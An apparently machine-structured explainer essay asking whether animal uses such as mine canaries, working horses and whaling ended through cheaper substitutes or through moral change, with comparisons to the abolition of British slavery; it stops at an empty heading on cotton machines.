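# Technological substitution as the route by which animal use ends

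## What is the difference between ending an animal use by substitution and ending it by moral change?

Animal use means keeping, killing or experimenting on animals to obtain a good or service for humans. The large categories are food, clothing, transport and laboratory testing, and there are many smaller ones. Some of these uses have ended or shrunk to very little. One explanation is that people stop using an animal when something cheaper or better does its work. Another is that people come to think the use is wrong and give it up. Often both happen at around the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered. The answer affects what to expect for the animals that humans still use in enormous numbers.

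British coal miners used to take canaries underground to warn them of poisonous gas. In 1986 the government announced that it would phase out the birds, more than 200 of which were still in use. Hand-held electronic detectors replaced them because they would be cheaper in the long run and more effective, according to the BBC's *Coal mine canaries made redundant*. Miners had often treated the canaries as pets, as the magazine Nautilus recounts, but the birds were replaced anyway. By contrast, the interviewer in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* mentions not eating pork or chicken for reasons of animal welfare, though both are on sale everywhere and are still useful as food. A fall in the price of bacon would presumably not change that person's mind, whereas mines might have gone on using canaries if the birds had been cheap and reliable enough.

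### Terms

A substitute is a product or method that does the job an animal did, without the animal. Whether something qualifies depends on how one describes the job. Beans feed a person as pork does, but they do not taste like pork. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, a philosophical study of how technology alters morals, point out that vegetarian diets are already feasible but many meat-eaters still decline them, partly because they find the taste and texture of the alternatives unsatisfying. What counts as doing without the animal is also disputed. Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells in a vessel instead of in an animal's body. The animal advocate Cortale (2026), in *A Rebuttal to Jon Hochschartner's "Cultivated Meat and Moral Argument"*, objects that a product that starts from animal cells is not made without the animal.

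Displacement is the fall in animal use that a substitute causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a country slaughters 100 million chickens a year when a substitute goes on sale, and 110 million a year ten years later. If slaughter would otherwise have reached 130 million, the substitute has displaced 20 million birds a year, even though slaughter rose. If it would have reached 110 million anyway, the substitute has displaced none, however well it sells.

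An animal or a worker is obsolete when a substitute makes its service worth less than it costs, as happened to the canary by 1986. Residual use is the part of an animal use that continues after a substitute has replaced the rest.

Moral change is a lasting shift in what people think they owe to others, strong enough to change conduct or law even when they must give something up. Hopster and colleagues describe a "Janus-faced" situation in the West, where concern about animal suffering has grown while the production and consumption of meat in Europe and North America have risen steadily since the 1960s. By this definition, the growing concern counts as moral change only where people have given something up for it, as some have by changing their diets or accepting stricter rules on animal experiments.

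### Four routes to the end of a use

Two quantities help distinguish substitution from moral change. Let A be the user's advantage from using the animal rather than the best alternative, counting money, taste, convenience and anything else the user cares about apart from morality. Let M be the most the user would sacrifice to avoid doing what they think is wrong. The user stops when M is greater than A. A better substitute lowers A, and a stronger moral conviction raises M.

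A substitute can win solely by offering better value for money. When it does, A falls below zero and the use ends even if M is zero. The canary is a small example, and working horses and hunted whales are the large ones people usually cite.

A substitute can also make it easier to act on an existing moral view. M is above zero but too small to outweigh A, so people disapprove of the use but continue it until a new product lowers A below M. Hopster and colleagues call this a change in moral payoffs. Members of a group already regard a practice as wrong, or at least not ideal, but believe it would be too burdensome to act differently. When technology reduces that burden, they begin to act on their belief. Hopster and colleagues suggest that such a shift can be fairly quick, particularly if activists publicise the alternative. The use would have continued without the product or without the disapproval,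 so it is hard to divide credit between them.

Sometimes people develop a substitute because of moral objections to the use it replaces. This is induced substitution. Hopster and colleagues give a parallel from outside the treatment of animals. In the 1950s, the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick funded part of the hormone research behind the contraceptive pill, for social and moral ends. Meat alternatives fit the same pattern, they add, to the extent that concern for animals or the climate drives their development. Induced substitution is easy to miss because the eventual buyers may have no moral view, so someone who studied only them would conclude that price alone explained the change. It requires objectors to care enough to fund research, which is much less demanding than requiring everyone to care enough to give up meat.

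The remaining possibility is that people give up a use that has no substitute. A stays positive, but M rises above it. The interviewer who refuses pork and chicken is near this end of the scale, at least if no other food gives the same pleasure. A whole society usually needs a law to take this step. That complicates the comparison of A and M, because a majority that loses little can impose the law on a minority of farmers or owners who lose a great deal and may see nothing wrong with what they do.

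### The two theses

According to the obsolescence thesis, exploitation ends mainly because it stops being useful. Aristotle gives an early version of this idea in Book I of the *Politics*. He divides tools into lifeless ones, such as a ship's rudder, and living ones, such as the lookout, and counts the slave among the living. He then imagines tools that do their own work by obeying or anticipating commands. If the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, he writes, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves." The idea extends easily to animals, since he also calls the ox the poor man's slave and says that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way, for bodily labour.

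Aristotle does not rest his defence of slavery on need alone, since he goes on to argue that it is right for those whom nature has fitted to it. The passage should therefore not be read as a prediction or a protest. He also qualifies the example immediately, saying that a shuttle produces cloth, whereas a slave assists in the conduct of life, which is a different kind of service. It seems to follow that if looms ran themselves, masters would no longer need weavers but would still want household slaves, so some use of slaves would remain.

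The animal-rights writer Jon Hochschartner is a modern advocate of the thesis. In *Cultivated meat and 'technological solutionism'* (2025), he argues that technology has weakened industries built on animals more often than activists have. He takes his examples, horses and whales, from Paul Shapiro, who wrote a book on cultivated meat (critics of the whale story include Lienhard, in *The Whale Oil Myth*). Two cases chosen by an advocate cannot establish what happens most often, and Hochschartner invites others to produce a competing history. He also doesn't think technology is enough. He expects animal farming to be more entrenched than whaling or horse transport, and he wants activists to win public money for cultivated meat, defend the young industry against incumbents, make the product acceptable, and eventually build support for taxing and then outlawing meat from slaughter.

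A more general reason to expect obsolescence to matter most for animals is that moral circles may settle at a fixed point, including the powerful and excluding those whose care takes more resources than they contribute. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how moral concern spreads, lists this possibility among the arguments for food technology, as one consideration among many, not as a finding. Including more humans has benefited those already inside the circle, through economic growth and less violence between groups, but including chickens and fish would bring no such benefit. If that is correct, M will stay low for most animals and only a fall in A can help them.

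The moral-change thesis is that people must judge an animal use wrong before they will give it up when doing so requires sacrifice, or keep it banned. In Abolitionist Approach's *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, the legal scholar Gary Francione argues that advocates must state unequivocally that all animal use is exploitation and that they want it to end. Animal People Forum's *3 Big Changes We Need in the Farmed Animal Movement* takes a milder position, recommending that advocates promote animal-free food but keep a moral focus, so that public concern widens along with the market. The best-known precedent for the thesis is the abolition of slavery, which was not inevitable according to the historian Christopher Brown, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed.

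The argument that moral change ends animal use is mostly about what price doesn't explain. A cheaper product gives people a reason to stop buying the old one, but not to forbid it or to spare the animals for which nobody has invented a replacement. Moral judgement, however, is clearly not sufficient. Another speaker in the Asterisk interview says that people know perfectly well that eating animals is cruel and unnecessary, and do it anyway because that is what people do.

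Both sides can therefore accept many of the same facts and still disagree about whether a given use would have ended without the substitute, and whether it would have ended without the objection. These questions are hard to settle because the substitute and the objection influence each other. Hopster and colleagues observe that when people can see no viable alternative to a practice, they may fail to notice that it raises a moral question. They draw on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argued in 2010 that critics of an institution gain force once there is a plausible alternative that would not leave people much worse off. In *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery* (2018), Pleasants criticises the idea that the way to deal with wrongs built into a social structure is to improve the moral psychology of individuals. Hochschartner (2026), in *Cultivated meat and moral argument*,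 makes a similar claim in Marxist terms, that a change in how society produces things will make more people receptive to the case against using animals. In its economic history of abolition, *Structural Transformation and Value Change* adds that industrial growth can shift power towards groups with different values and little stake in the old system. In all these accounts the economic change comes first, but moral conviction is still part of how the use ends.

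### Four tests

Historians cannot test whether an animal use would have ended without the substitute or without the people who objected to it. But they can ask four questions about any use that has ended, and the answers are likely to differ depending on whether substitution or moral change ended it.

| Route | Was the use still profitable when it ended? | Which came first, substitute or objection? | What happened to uses with no substitute? | Did the use return when it paid again? |
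|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute wins on price alone | No | Substitute, with objection late or absent | They continued | Yes |
| Substitute makes a moral view cheap to act on | Perhaps, but less than before | Objection | They drew criticism and mostly continued | In part |
| Objection pays for the substitute | Either | Objection | Objectors sought substitutes for them too | Depends on how many people shared the objection |
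| Use given up with no substitute | Yes | Objection | They declined as well | No |

If owners were still making money when an animal use stopped, price alone cannot have stopped it. A use becoming unprofitable before it ended is much weaker evidence that price alone was responsible, because objectors can destroy profits. Hochschartner gives the example of a protest outside a fur shop, where the protesters are usually threatening the business rather than trying to persuade the owner, who has already heard their arguments. If the shop loses money and closes after a year of protests, the cause is still a moral objection. Taxes and welfare rules can also destroy profits, so one has to find out why a use became unprofitable before attributing its end to substitution.

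The order of events is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If nobody objected to a use until after it had collapsed, objection neither caused the collapse nor funded the substitute. But an early objection proves very little. Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust, though no self-moving shuttle yet existed to replace slaves' work. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah stresses the same delay in his work on moral revolutions. As a reviewer in the New York Review of Books summarises it, people had condemned duelling, footbinding and slavery for a long time before anyone's behaviour changed. It is also hard to date the substitute. Electronic gas sensors go back to the mid-1920s, according to Nautilus, yet British mines kept using canaries for another sixty years. The relevant date is when the substitute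 became good enough and cheap enough, which is often hard to determine.

Uses with no substitute are probably the most informative, because no cheaper alternative can draw buyers away. The sociologist Wrenn complains that cultured meat does nothing for dairy cows, laying hens, wool sheep or racehorses. If cultured meat took over the meat market and those other uses carried on as before, that would suggest that buyers had switched for reasons of price or taste. If the other uses shrank too, a wider moral objection may have contributed. Neither result would be conclusive. A use that survives tends to be one in which the animal is especially hard to replace, so A is large, and its survival is compatible with a real but modest M. People may also have objected to one particular cruelty rather than to animal use as such. The uses are also economically linked. If nobody slaughtered cattle for beef,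 leather would become more expensive, and a decline in its use would then be weak evidence of moral change.

If an abandoned animal use returns, that is strong evidence that only cost or performance had kept it away. Tomlinson, writing for International Coal News in about 2006, reported that rescuers at an Indian coal mine where 14 men were trapped had gone back to detecting gas with birds, using two local munias. A miner told the Hindustan Times that he and his colleagues had more faith in the munia than in any advanced technology. The birds came back because of trust rather than price, and no settled objection prevented it, though an emergency with lives at stake would severely test anyone's scruples. It is harder to interpret a use that doesn't return. Substitutes seldom disappear, so most abandoned uses never become profitable again, and when one does, the breeding stock, skills and equipment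 may all be gone. The clearest sign of moral change would be a ban that legislators keep in force even though a profitable trade could resume without it.

The answer matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that humans do. AGI could make human workers obsolete, and if moral circles exclude those who are more of a burden than a benefit, humans could be excluded too. If moral concern can instead protect beings who are no longer useful, there is more reason to place hope in a humanlike AGI, one whose builders model its motives on human social instincts such as compassion and the wish for approval.

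## What happened to working horses and hunted whales when substitutes arrived?

Horses and whales are the two large cases usually cited for substitution. The horse fits about as well as any historical case could, but the whale fits less well because whalers killed far more whales after petroleum arrived than before, and writers still disagree about whether substitutes or bans finally stopped them.

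### How engines replaced horses

New transport technology at first gave horses more work. After England's great age of canal building began around 1750, total demand for horses held steady or grew, because cheaper transport led people to send much more freight. Some observers had expected the country to need far fewer horses, since a horse towing a barge can move about fifty times the weight it can pull in a cart.

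Railways threatened horses more directly. In early 1830, before the railway opened, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But horses still had to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. American cities filled with horses too. New Yorkers took about 30 million trips in horse-drawn carriages in 1860 and more than 100 million a year by the end of the decade, according to Wagner's *Whale blubber and horse manure* (2011). By the 1890s, the city's 200,000 horses were producing 2,500 tons of manure a day.

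The internal combustion engine had a different effect because, in cars, lorries and tractors, it could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. It replaced city horses first. The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode report in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that the number of US horses living off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and by 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals were left. The economist Wassily Leontief cited this collapse as a warning to human workers.

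Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors could do only part of their job. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports that the first gasoline models, on sale from 1902, weighed between 20,000 and 30,000 pounds. Ford's much smaller Fordson followed in 1917, and a price war cut its price to $395 in 1922. It ploughed well but sat too low to drive through a field of growing corn or cotton. International Harvester's Farmall solved that problem in the mid-1920s with high clearance and small front wheels. Around the same time, manufacturers added the power take-off, a rotating shaft that lets the engine drive a mower or harvester directly. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. In 1934 a smaller, cheaper model allowed farmers who owned a single horse or mule to replace it with a tractor.

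International Harvester told customers in a 1915 booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. That was fair for the tractors of the day, but within about 25 years most farms no longer needed any horses.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
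| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

These figures come from Olmstead and Rhode, who estimated the 1920 share of farms with animals from later data. In 1940, 77 per cent of farms still had no tractor. More than half had horses or mules and no tractor, and under 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. These counts understate how far tractors had replaced animals, because large farms had bought tractors first. Tractors already supplied about two-thirds of the pulling power.

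Horses also survived for a time because the tractor made them cheaper. As farmers switched, demand for horses fell, and by 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half its 1915 price, adjusted for inflation. Feed became cheaper too, partly because land that had fed horses could now grow other crops. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South, which may have helped delay the tractor's adoption there. Cheap feed wasn't enough to keep horses in use in the end, because they also needed shelter and daily care.

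Many studies have found little difference in cost between horses and tractors over several decades. Olmstead and Rhode think this is misleading, because horse prices adjusted until the existing animals were worth using. They look instead at whether it paid to produce new ones, by dividing the price of a mature horse by the cost of rearing a colt. If the ratio is below one, it is cheaper to buy an existing horse than to raise another. They found that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the horse population by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. Farmers were still working millions of horses in the mid-1920s, but from then on horses accounted for only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power, except at the bottom of the Depression.

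### What became of the horses

Most of the decline came from reduced breeding. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of the country's horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. The fall in births also explains why the total peaked in 1918 but the number of working-age animals kept rising until 1923.

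Slaughterhouses took few of the displaced animals at first. According to Olmstead and Rhode, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940, and federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them, or 6 per cent. The share rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s but stayed below half. Most of the meat became dog and cat food. The figures leave out animals killed outside these plants, so they probably understate the killing.

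Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this partly to affection, and think that reluctance to sell horses for meat must have slowed the changeover. Keeping a horse was a sacrifice, since a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year whether or not it worked. In the earlier comparison of advantage (A) with moral sacrifice (M), these farmers had an M above zero. But their attachment was to particular animals, so it gave them no reason to breed new horses that had no work to do.

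The remaining uses are mostly ones that require a horse, such as racing, riding and carriage trips for tourists. The United States still had 5.3 million horses and related animals at the start of 1999, according to a national survey, with more on farms than in 1960. Almost all were kept for recreation.

### Did petroleum save the whales?

Whalers boiled oil from the blubber of right whales and other species. They valued the sperm whale for a finer oil and for spermaceti, a waxy substance in its head that made bright, clean candles. In the popular account, kerosene ended this whaling. An 1861 Vanity Fair cartoon shows whales holding a ball to celebrate the discovery of oil in Pennsylvania.

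The catch figures suggest the celebration was premature. Crews on sailing ships killed about 300,000 sperm whales between the early 1700s and the end of the 1800s, according to Scientific American's *World's Whaling Slaughter Tallied at 3 Million*. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that whalers killed 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including 178,811 that the Soviet Union had never declared. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only sperm whales, but the killing of sperm whales also accelerated. Whalers killed as many of them between 1900 and the early 1960s as sailing crews had in nearly two centuries, and then as many again in the following decade.

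The sociologist Richard York argues in a 2017 essay, *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, recounted in an article on Resilience, that fossil fuels made whaling deadlier. Coal and diesel ships could pursue blue and fin whales, which were too fast for rowing boats. Factory ships processed carcasses at sea and needed fuel for their freezers as well as their engines. Explosive harpoons made whales easier to kill. Scarcity did little to slow the industry because whalers who had depleted one species moved on to the next.

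Whalers also found new customers. In the early 1900s chemists learned to hydrogenate oils, turning liquid oil into solid fat by adding hydrogen. Manufacturers could then make margarine from whale oil, and this became its main use, according to Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren’t sufficient to solve environmental problems*. Between 1932 and 1936 whale oil made up 37 per cent of the content of British margarine and 13 per cent of the content of soap. It also went into lubricants, cosmetics and nitroglycerine. Whalers were killing about 8,000 whales a year when Abraham Gesner introduced kerosene in 1846, and they killed more than 80,000 in a single year in the 1960s.

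In *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, Messinger and Trembath argue that substitutes ended whaling for light in the nineteenth century, then made it possible to end whaling for everything else in the twentieth. They accept that petroleum made industrial whaling possible. Their article appeared in the journal of Breakthrough, an organisation that has long held that better technology does the most to spare nature.

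#### Whaling for light

American whale-oil production peaked before 1850 and had fallen to less than half its peak by the time kerosene became common, so it is hard to credit kerosene with that fall. The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi, whose work Wagner describes, concluded that whalers were running out of whales. The whaling fleet kept growing for about a decade after production began to fall, which suggests that crews were hunting as hard as ever but finding fewer whales. Then the Civil War kept Union whalers in port, and by 1865 kerosene had taken so much of the market that many ships weren't worth refitting.

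Messinger and Trembath reply that whale oil had other competitors long before petroleum. By 1860 American sales of lard oil were worth nearly as much as those of sperm oil. Camphene and other plant-based fuels had about a tenth of the market for lighting and lubrication. Many towns lit their streets with gas made from coal, which became cheaper in the United States after a 75 per cent cut in British coal tariffs in 1846. Sperm oil was by then an expensive product for lighthouses, street lamps and wealthy homes. According to an essay from the University of Houston, whale oil was never competitive as a lamp fuel, and a heavy tax on alcohol helped petroleum at the expense of camphene.

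Messinger and Trembath also point out that sperm whale numbers had fallen only modestly, which they see as a problem for Bardi's argument. The objection isn't decisive, because whales could have become hard to find in the areas ships usually visited while remaining plentiful elsewhere. Scarcer whales would also have made the oil more expensive, helping lard and gas compete. It seems safe to say that substitutes ended whaling for light, but kerosene was only the last of several, and depletion and war both contributed.

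#### Bans or synthetic oil?

What stopped whaling the second time is more disputed. Ed Conway, the economics editor of Sky News, says the bans came first. In a passage that a commenter quoted in the online thread *Also the antifungus cream I’m using has synthetic sperm whale oil*, he argues that they created a shortage of whale oil, which forced lubricant makers to look for alternatives. Research spending on synthetic esters, compounds similar to those in sperm oil, then rose sharply in the 1970s. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz also credits regulation in his book *More and More and More*.

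Messinger and Trembath call this clearly false and argue that the substitutes came before the bans. In 1939 a Gulf Oil employee patented a way of treating sperm oil, or a synthetic equivalent, to make additives for high-pressure lubricants. At an industry meeting in 1971, one specialist reported that factories were already using replacements that matched sperm oil additives in price and performance. Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The International Whaling Commission, which governments had set up in 1946 to limit catches, agreed in 1982 to a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. The commission had failed for decades before that, and Messinger and Trembath say it succeeded only once replacements were economical.

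This chronology is good evidence that some people worked on substitutes before the bans, but it doesn't show that the substitutes led to the bans. Another speaker at the 1971 meeting said that relatively few replacements would match all of sperm oil's qualities. In 1970, the US government had also listed the sperm whale under the Endangered Species Conservation Act of 1969, restricting imports of the oil. So lubricant makers in 1971 already had a legal reason to want a replacement, as Conway's account would predict. Most likely, chemists knew roughly what to make, and regulation gave companies a stronger reason to make it.

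The price of substitutes also cannot explain all of the whaling. The Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales, nearly a fifth of the century's total, to meet targets in state economic plans. Resilience reports that in the 1960s Soviet crews took most of the humpbacks around Australia and New Zealand, although the country did not need the oil or meat. A cheaper lubricant would probably not have stopped them.

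Depletion explains the decline of whaling better for some species than for others. Chemistry World says that whaling ended only when almost no whales were left, citing fewer than 5,000 humpbacks and less than 1 per cent of the original number of blue whales. Sperm whales were not so close to disappearing. *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales* (Whitehead and Shin, 2022) estimates, with wide margins of error, that there were about 1.95 million before commercial hunting began and 736,000 in 1993. Yet the annual catch had dropped below 500 by about 1983, three years before the moratorium took effect. Something other than a shortage of sperm whales was keeping the catch low, whether national restrictions, weak demand or both.

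Campaigners may also have mattered. In Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020), the writer and farmer Chris Smaje notes that substitutes for almost every whale product existed long before the 1982 moratorium. He thinks the moratorium also owed something to falling catches, fear of extinction, geopolitics, and protests by groups such as Greenpeace, and that nobody can say how much each contributed. Messinger and Trembath's best argument still holds, because governments are more willing to ban a product when they expect to manage without it, but a ban would have been unnecessary if substitutes had been enough by themselves.

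### Applying the four tests

The two peaks in whaling need separate treatment, because different things ended them.

| Test | US farm horses | Whaling for lamp oil | Twentieth-century whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the use still profitable when it ended? | Not for most farm work | Much less than before | Probably not for most countries, but some wanted to continue |
| Which came first, substitute or objection? | Substitute | Substitutes, with few objectors | Some substitutes came first, but better ones and protest grew together |
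| What happened to uses with no substitute? | Racing and riding continued | Whalers went on selling baleen for corsets | The moratorium covered them too |
| Did the use return when it paid again? | Partly, in the 1930s | Yes, on a far larger scale | Not on any large scale |

The horse fits the route in which a substitute wins on price alone. People did care about horses, but they didn't want to end their work. In 1915 the magazine Prairie Farmer recommended tractors because they would spare horses the heaviest loads, but it told readers not to get rid of their horses. The organised opposition was to the tractor, which the Horse Association of America blamed for farm bankruptcies.

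The Depression is an unusually clean example of the fourth test. Real tractor prices rose, the ratio of horse prices to rearing costs recovered a little, and farmers bred more colts. They bred fewer when the ratio fell again in the late 1930s. No moral objection had formed in the meantime to stop farmers from going back to horses.

Moral objections also seem to have had little to do with the decline of whaling for lamp oil. A few religious communities refused to use lamps that burned whale oil, but they were too small to account for the collapse of the trade. When steamships and margarine made whaling profitable again, whalers returned and governments let them. If Americans had given up whale oil because they thought killing whales was wrong, we would expect at least some resistance to whaling's return.

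Of the three, only the end of twentieth-century whaling shows much sign of moral change. Japan, Norway, Iceland, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium or held out against it, so at least some people thought they had something to lose. The moratorium applied to whale meat, which synthetic oil doesn't replace. It has also lasted, and whalers have killed an average of only 12 sperm whales a year since 1986, according to Whitehead and Shin. But few countries now have much use for whale oil, so most that keep the ban give up very little. This is closer to a substitute making a moral view easy to act on than to people giving up something they badly wanted.

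### Narrow and general substitutes

A substitute is narrow if it takes over one of an animal's jobs, and general if it takes over nearly all of them. A narrow substitute can increase total use of the animal. Suppose a town keeps 100 horses on the road to the next city and 50 for local deliveries. A railway replaces 90 of the horses on the road, but it brings in so much freight that deliveries quadruple. The town now needs 10 horses on the road and 200 for deliveries, a total of 210 instead of 150. If lorries later take over both jobs, the town will need no horses.

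Canals made each horse more productive instead of replacing it, and the number of horses held up because demand for transport grew. Whaling shows that new technology can also create new uses for an animal or make it easier to exploit. Kerosene lowered A, the advantage of using whales, for people who wanted light. Hydrogenation raised it for margarine makers, and the explosive harpoon raised it for everyone by making whales cheaper to catch. A passage in Bunk shows that York, who later studied meat substitutes, is similarly doubtful that renewable energy will suppress fossil fuels.

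A substitute that at first replaces only one use of an animal may later replace others. Tractors were first used for ploughing and took about forty years to replace the whole team of horses. No single product replaced whale oil. Kerosene and then electricity replaced it in lighting, synthetic esters replaced it in lubricants, and margarine makers could use other fats. Some of these substitutes cause harm of their own. Messinger and Trembath note that consumption of palm oil, an ingredient in margarine and cosmetics, grew rapidly from the 1990s, creating a new environmental problem.

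Substitutes also affected the two animals differently. Farm horses exist because people pay to breed and feed them, so when their work lost its value, most of the horses that would have replaced them were never born. Whales live without anyone paying to keep them, so less demand for their oil means more living whales. Humpbacks now number about 135,000. Farmed chickens, pigs and cattle, like horses, exist because people pay to breed them, and a general substitute for them would mostly mean that farmers stopped doing so.

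## Did slavery and child labour end because machines replaced the workers?

No machine replaced the enslaved workers of the British Caribbean or the American South. Caribbean workers were still cutting sugar cane by hand when Parliament freed them in the 1830s, and people went on picking American cotton by hand for some eighty years after the Civil War. A weaker form of the obsolescence thesis could still be right if slavery had become unprofitable for some other reason, which historians have debated since 1944. Child labour is a more mixed case, because machines did take over some children's jobs, while rising wages let many parents manage without the income.

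### Was British slavery already in decline?

The historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made the best-known economic argument for why Britain abolished slavery in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). As the historian David Brion Davis summarises it in The New York Review of Books, Williams held that the slave trade and the plantations supplied much of the capital for Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that the industrial economy then outgrew them. The plantations began to decline with American independence. The planters had worn-out soil, inefficient labour and heavy debts, and they survived only because Britain shielded their sugar from foreign competition, which led them to grow too much. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but thought this overproduction was the real reason Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

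Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977), using the same kind of overseas trade statistics. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s, and its long decline began well after Parliament had cut off the supply of captive Africans to the colonies. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), put the peak at 21 per cent, in 1803–07. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising.

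Williams's case is stronger for 1833, because by then the colonies were losing ground to Cuba and Brazil. But the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 was a large part of the reason. Slave populations in most of the Caribbean were shrinking, so planters had depended on new captives to maintain their workforce. Between 1807 and 1834 the number of slaves fell by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and by 25.3 per cent in the newer sugar colonies. Yet the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together until emancipation.

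Kaufmann and Pape regard the decline thesis as discredited. Davis agrees that Drescher undercut a vital part of it, but complains that neither Drescher nor his supporters have explained why so many people at the time thought the islands were failing. Perhaps those people were thinking of older colonies such as Barbados.

The economic historian Gavin Wright defends a different part of Williams's argument. In *Slavery and Anglo‐American capitalism revisited* (2020), he argues that by the nineteenth century, industry and commerce in both Britain and the United States no longer needed slavery. That is compatible with Drescher's figures, because owners can profit from a practice that the wider economy could do without. Wright's argument may help explain why Britain could afford abolition, but it doesn't explain why Britain chose to pay for it.

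### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the slave trade cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the effort, mostly to disease. They reached the percentage by estimating eight separate losses.

| Loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, and supplies sold to traders | 0.55% |
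| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

These add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78, so either the total allows for some overlap or one of the numbers is wrong. A more serious uncertainty is how much business Britain would have done if it had never acted, because nearly nine-tenths of the estimated cost is lost trade and more expensive sugar. Merchants who left the slave trade could also put their ships and money to other uses, which would make the country's loss smaller than the value of the lost trade. But even half the estimate would exceed the roughly 0.81 per cent of national product a year that Norway, the most generous modern donor, gave in untied foreign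 aid between 1975 and 1996.

Drescher's figure is higher. According to Dello-Iacovo's *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* (2022), Drescher estimated that the end of British slavery and the resulting drop in sugar production cost 5 per cent of GDP. Dello-Iacovo doesn't give the calculation behind this figure. Kaufmann and Pape's figure is an average over sixty years of suppressing the slave trade, which is a different measure, so neither estimate can be used to check the other.

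The British knew that ending the slave trade and slavery would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, and officials projected that paying it off would require raising all taxes by 4 per cent for ten years. Between 1835 and 1846, duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost consumers at least £5 million a year.

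The navy's patrols off West Africa were controversial for the same reason, and some members of Parliament tried to end them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study of the parliamentary votes on the patrols, in which Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor in support for them. The post's author says he usually looks for self-interest behind political decisions.

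### Why people accepted the cost

By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery was immoral, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the early 1780s. The historian Asterisk interviewed has studied this gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it.

Kaufmann and Pape think religion made abolitionists willing to accept a loss of trade. The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and suffered legal penalties for it. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, and many feared that God would punish England for slavery. Losing trade seemed unimportant by comparison. M, the most people would sacrifice to avoid doing wrong, had become very large for this group, partly because they feared for themselves and their country.

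The Dissenters were never close to a majority, and their three largest sects made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807. They won abolition of the slave trade that year because conservative leaders needed to look responsive to the public and preferred ending a distant trade to reforming Parliament. After the Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters and could decide elections, so governments found it safer to fight the slave trade than to leave it alone.

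In *Capitalism and antislavery*, Drescher (1986) gives more credit to ordinary people, including working men and women. In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, almost twice the number who could vote. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since popular pressure gave the politicians a reason to bargain.

Economic change may also have shaped what people thought was wrong. The historian David Eltis, whose work Davis reviews, notes that earlier British writers had favoured low wages and even enslavement to make the poor work. By the late eighteenth century, employers were learning that people would work harder for higher pay if there were more things they wanted to buy. Coercion at home came to look unnecessary, which may have made coercion abroad look worse. But Eltis also finds that slavery remained profitable and that British policy went against the country's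 economic interest.

Britain's moral objections to slavery did not stop it from buying goods that slaves produced. Lancashire's mills relied on cotton grown by American slaves, and no other source could have replaced it. In 1846 Parliament equalised the sugar duties, which let in cheaper sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Demand for slaves there rose, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

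### Cotton machines before and after emancipation

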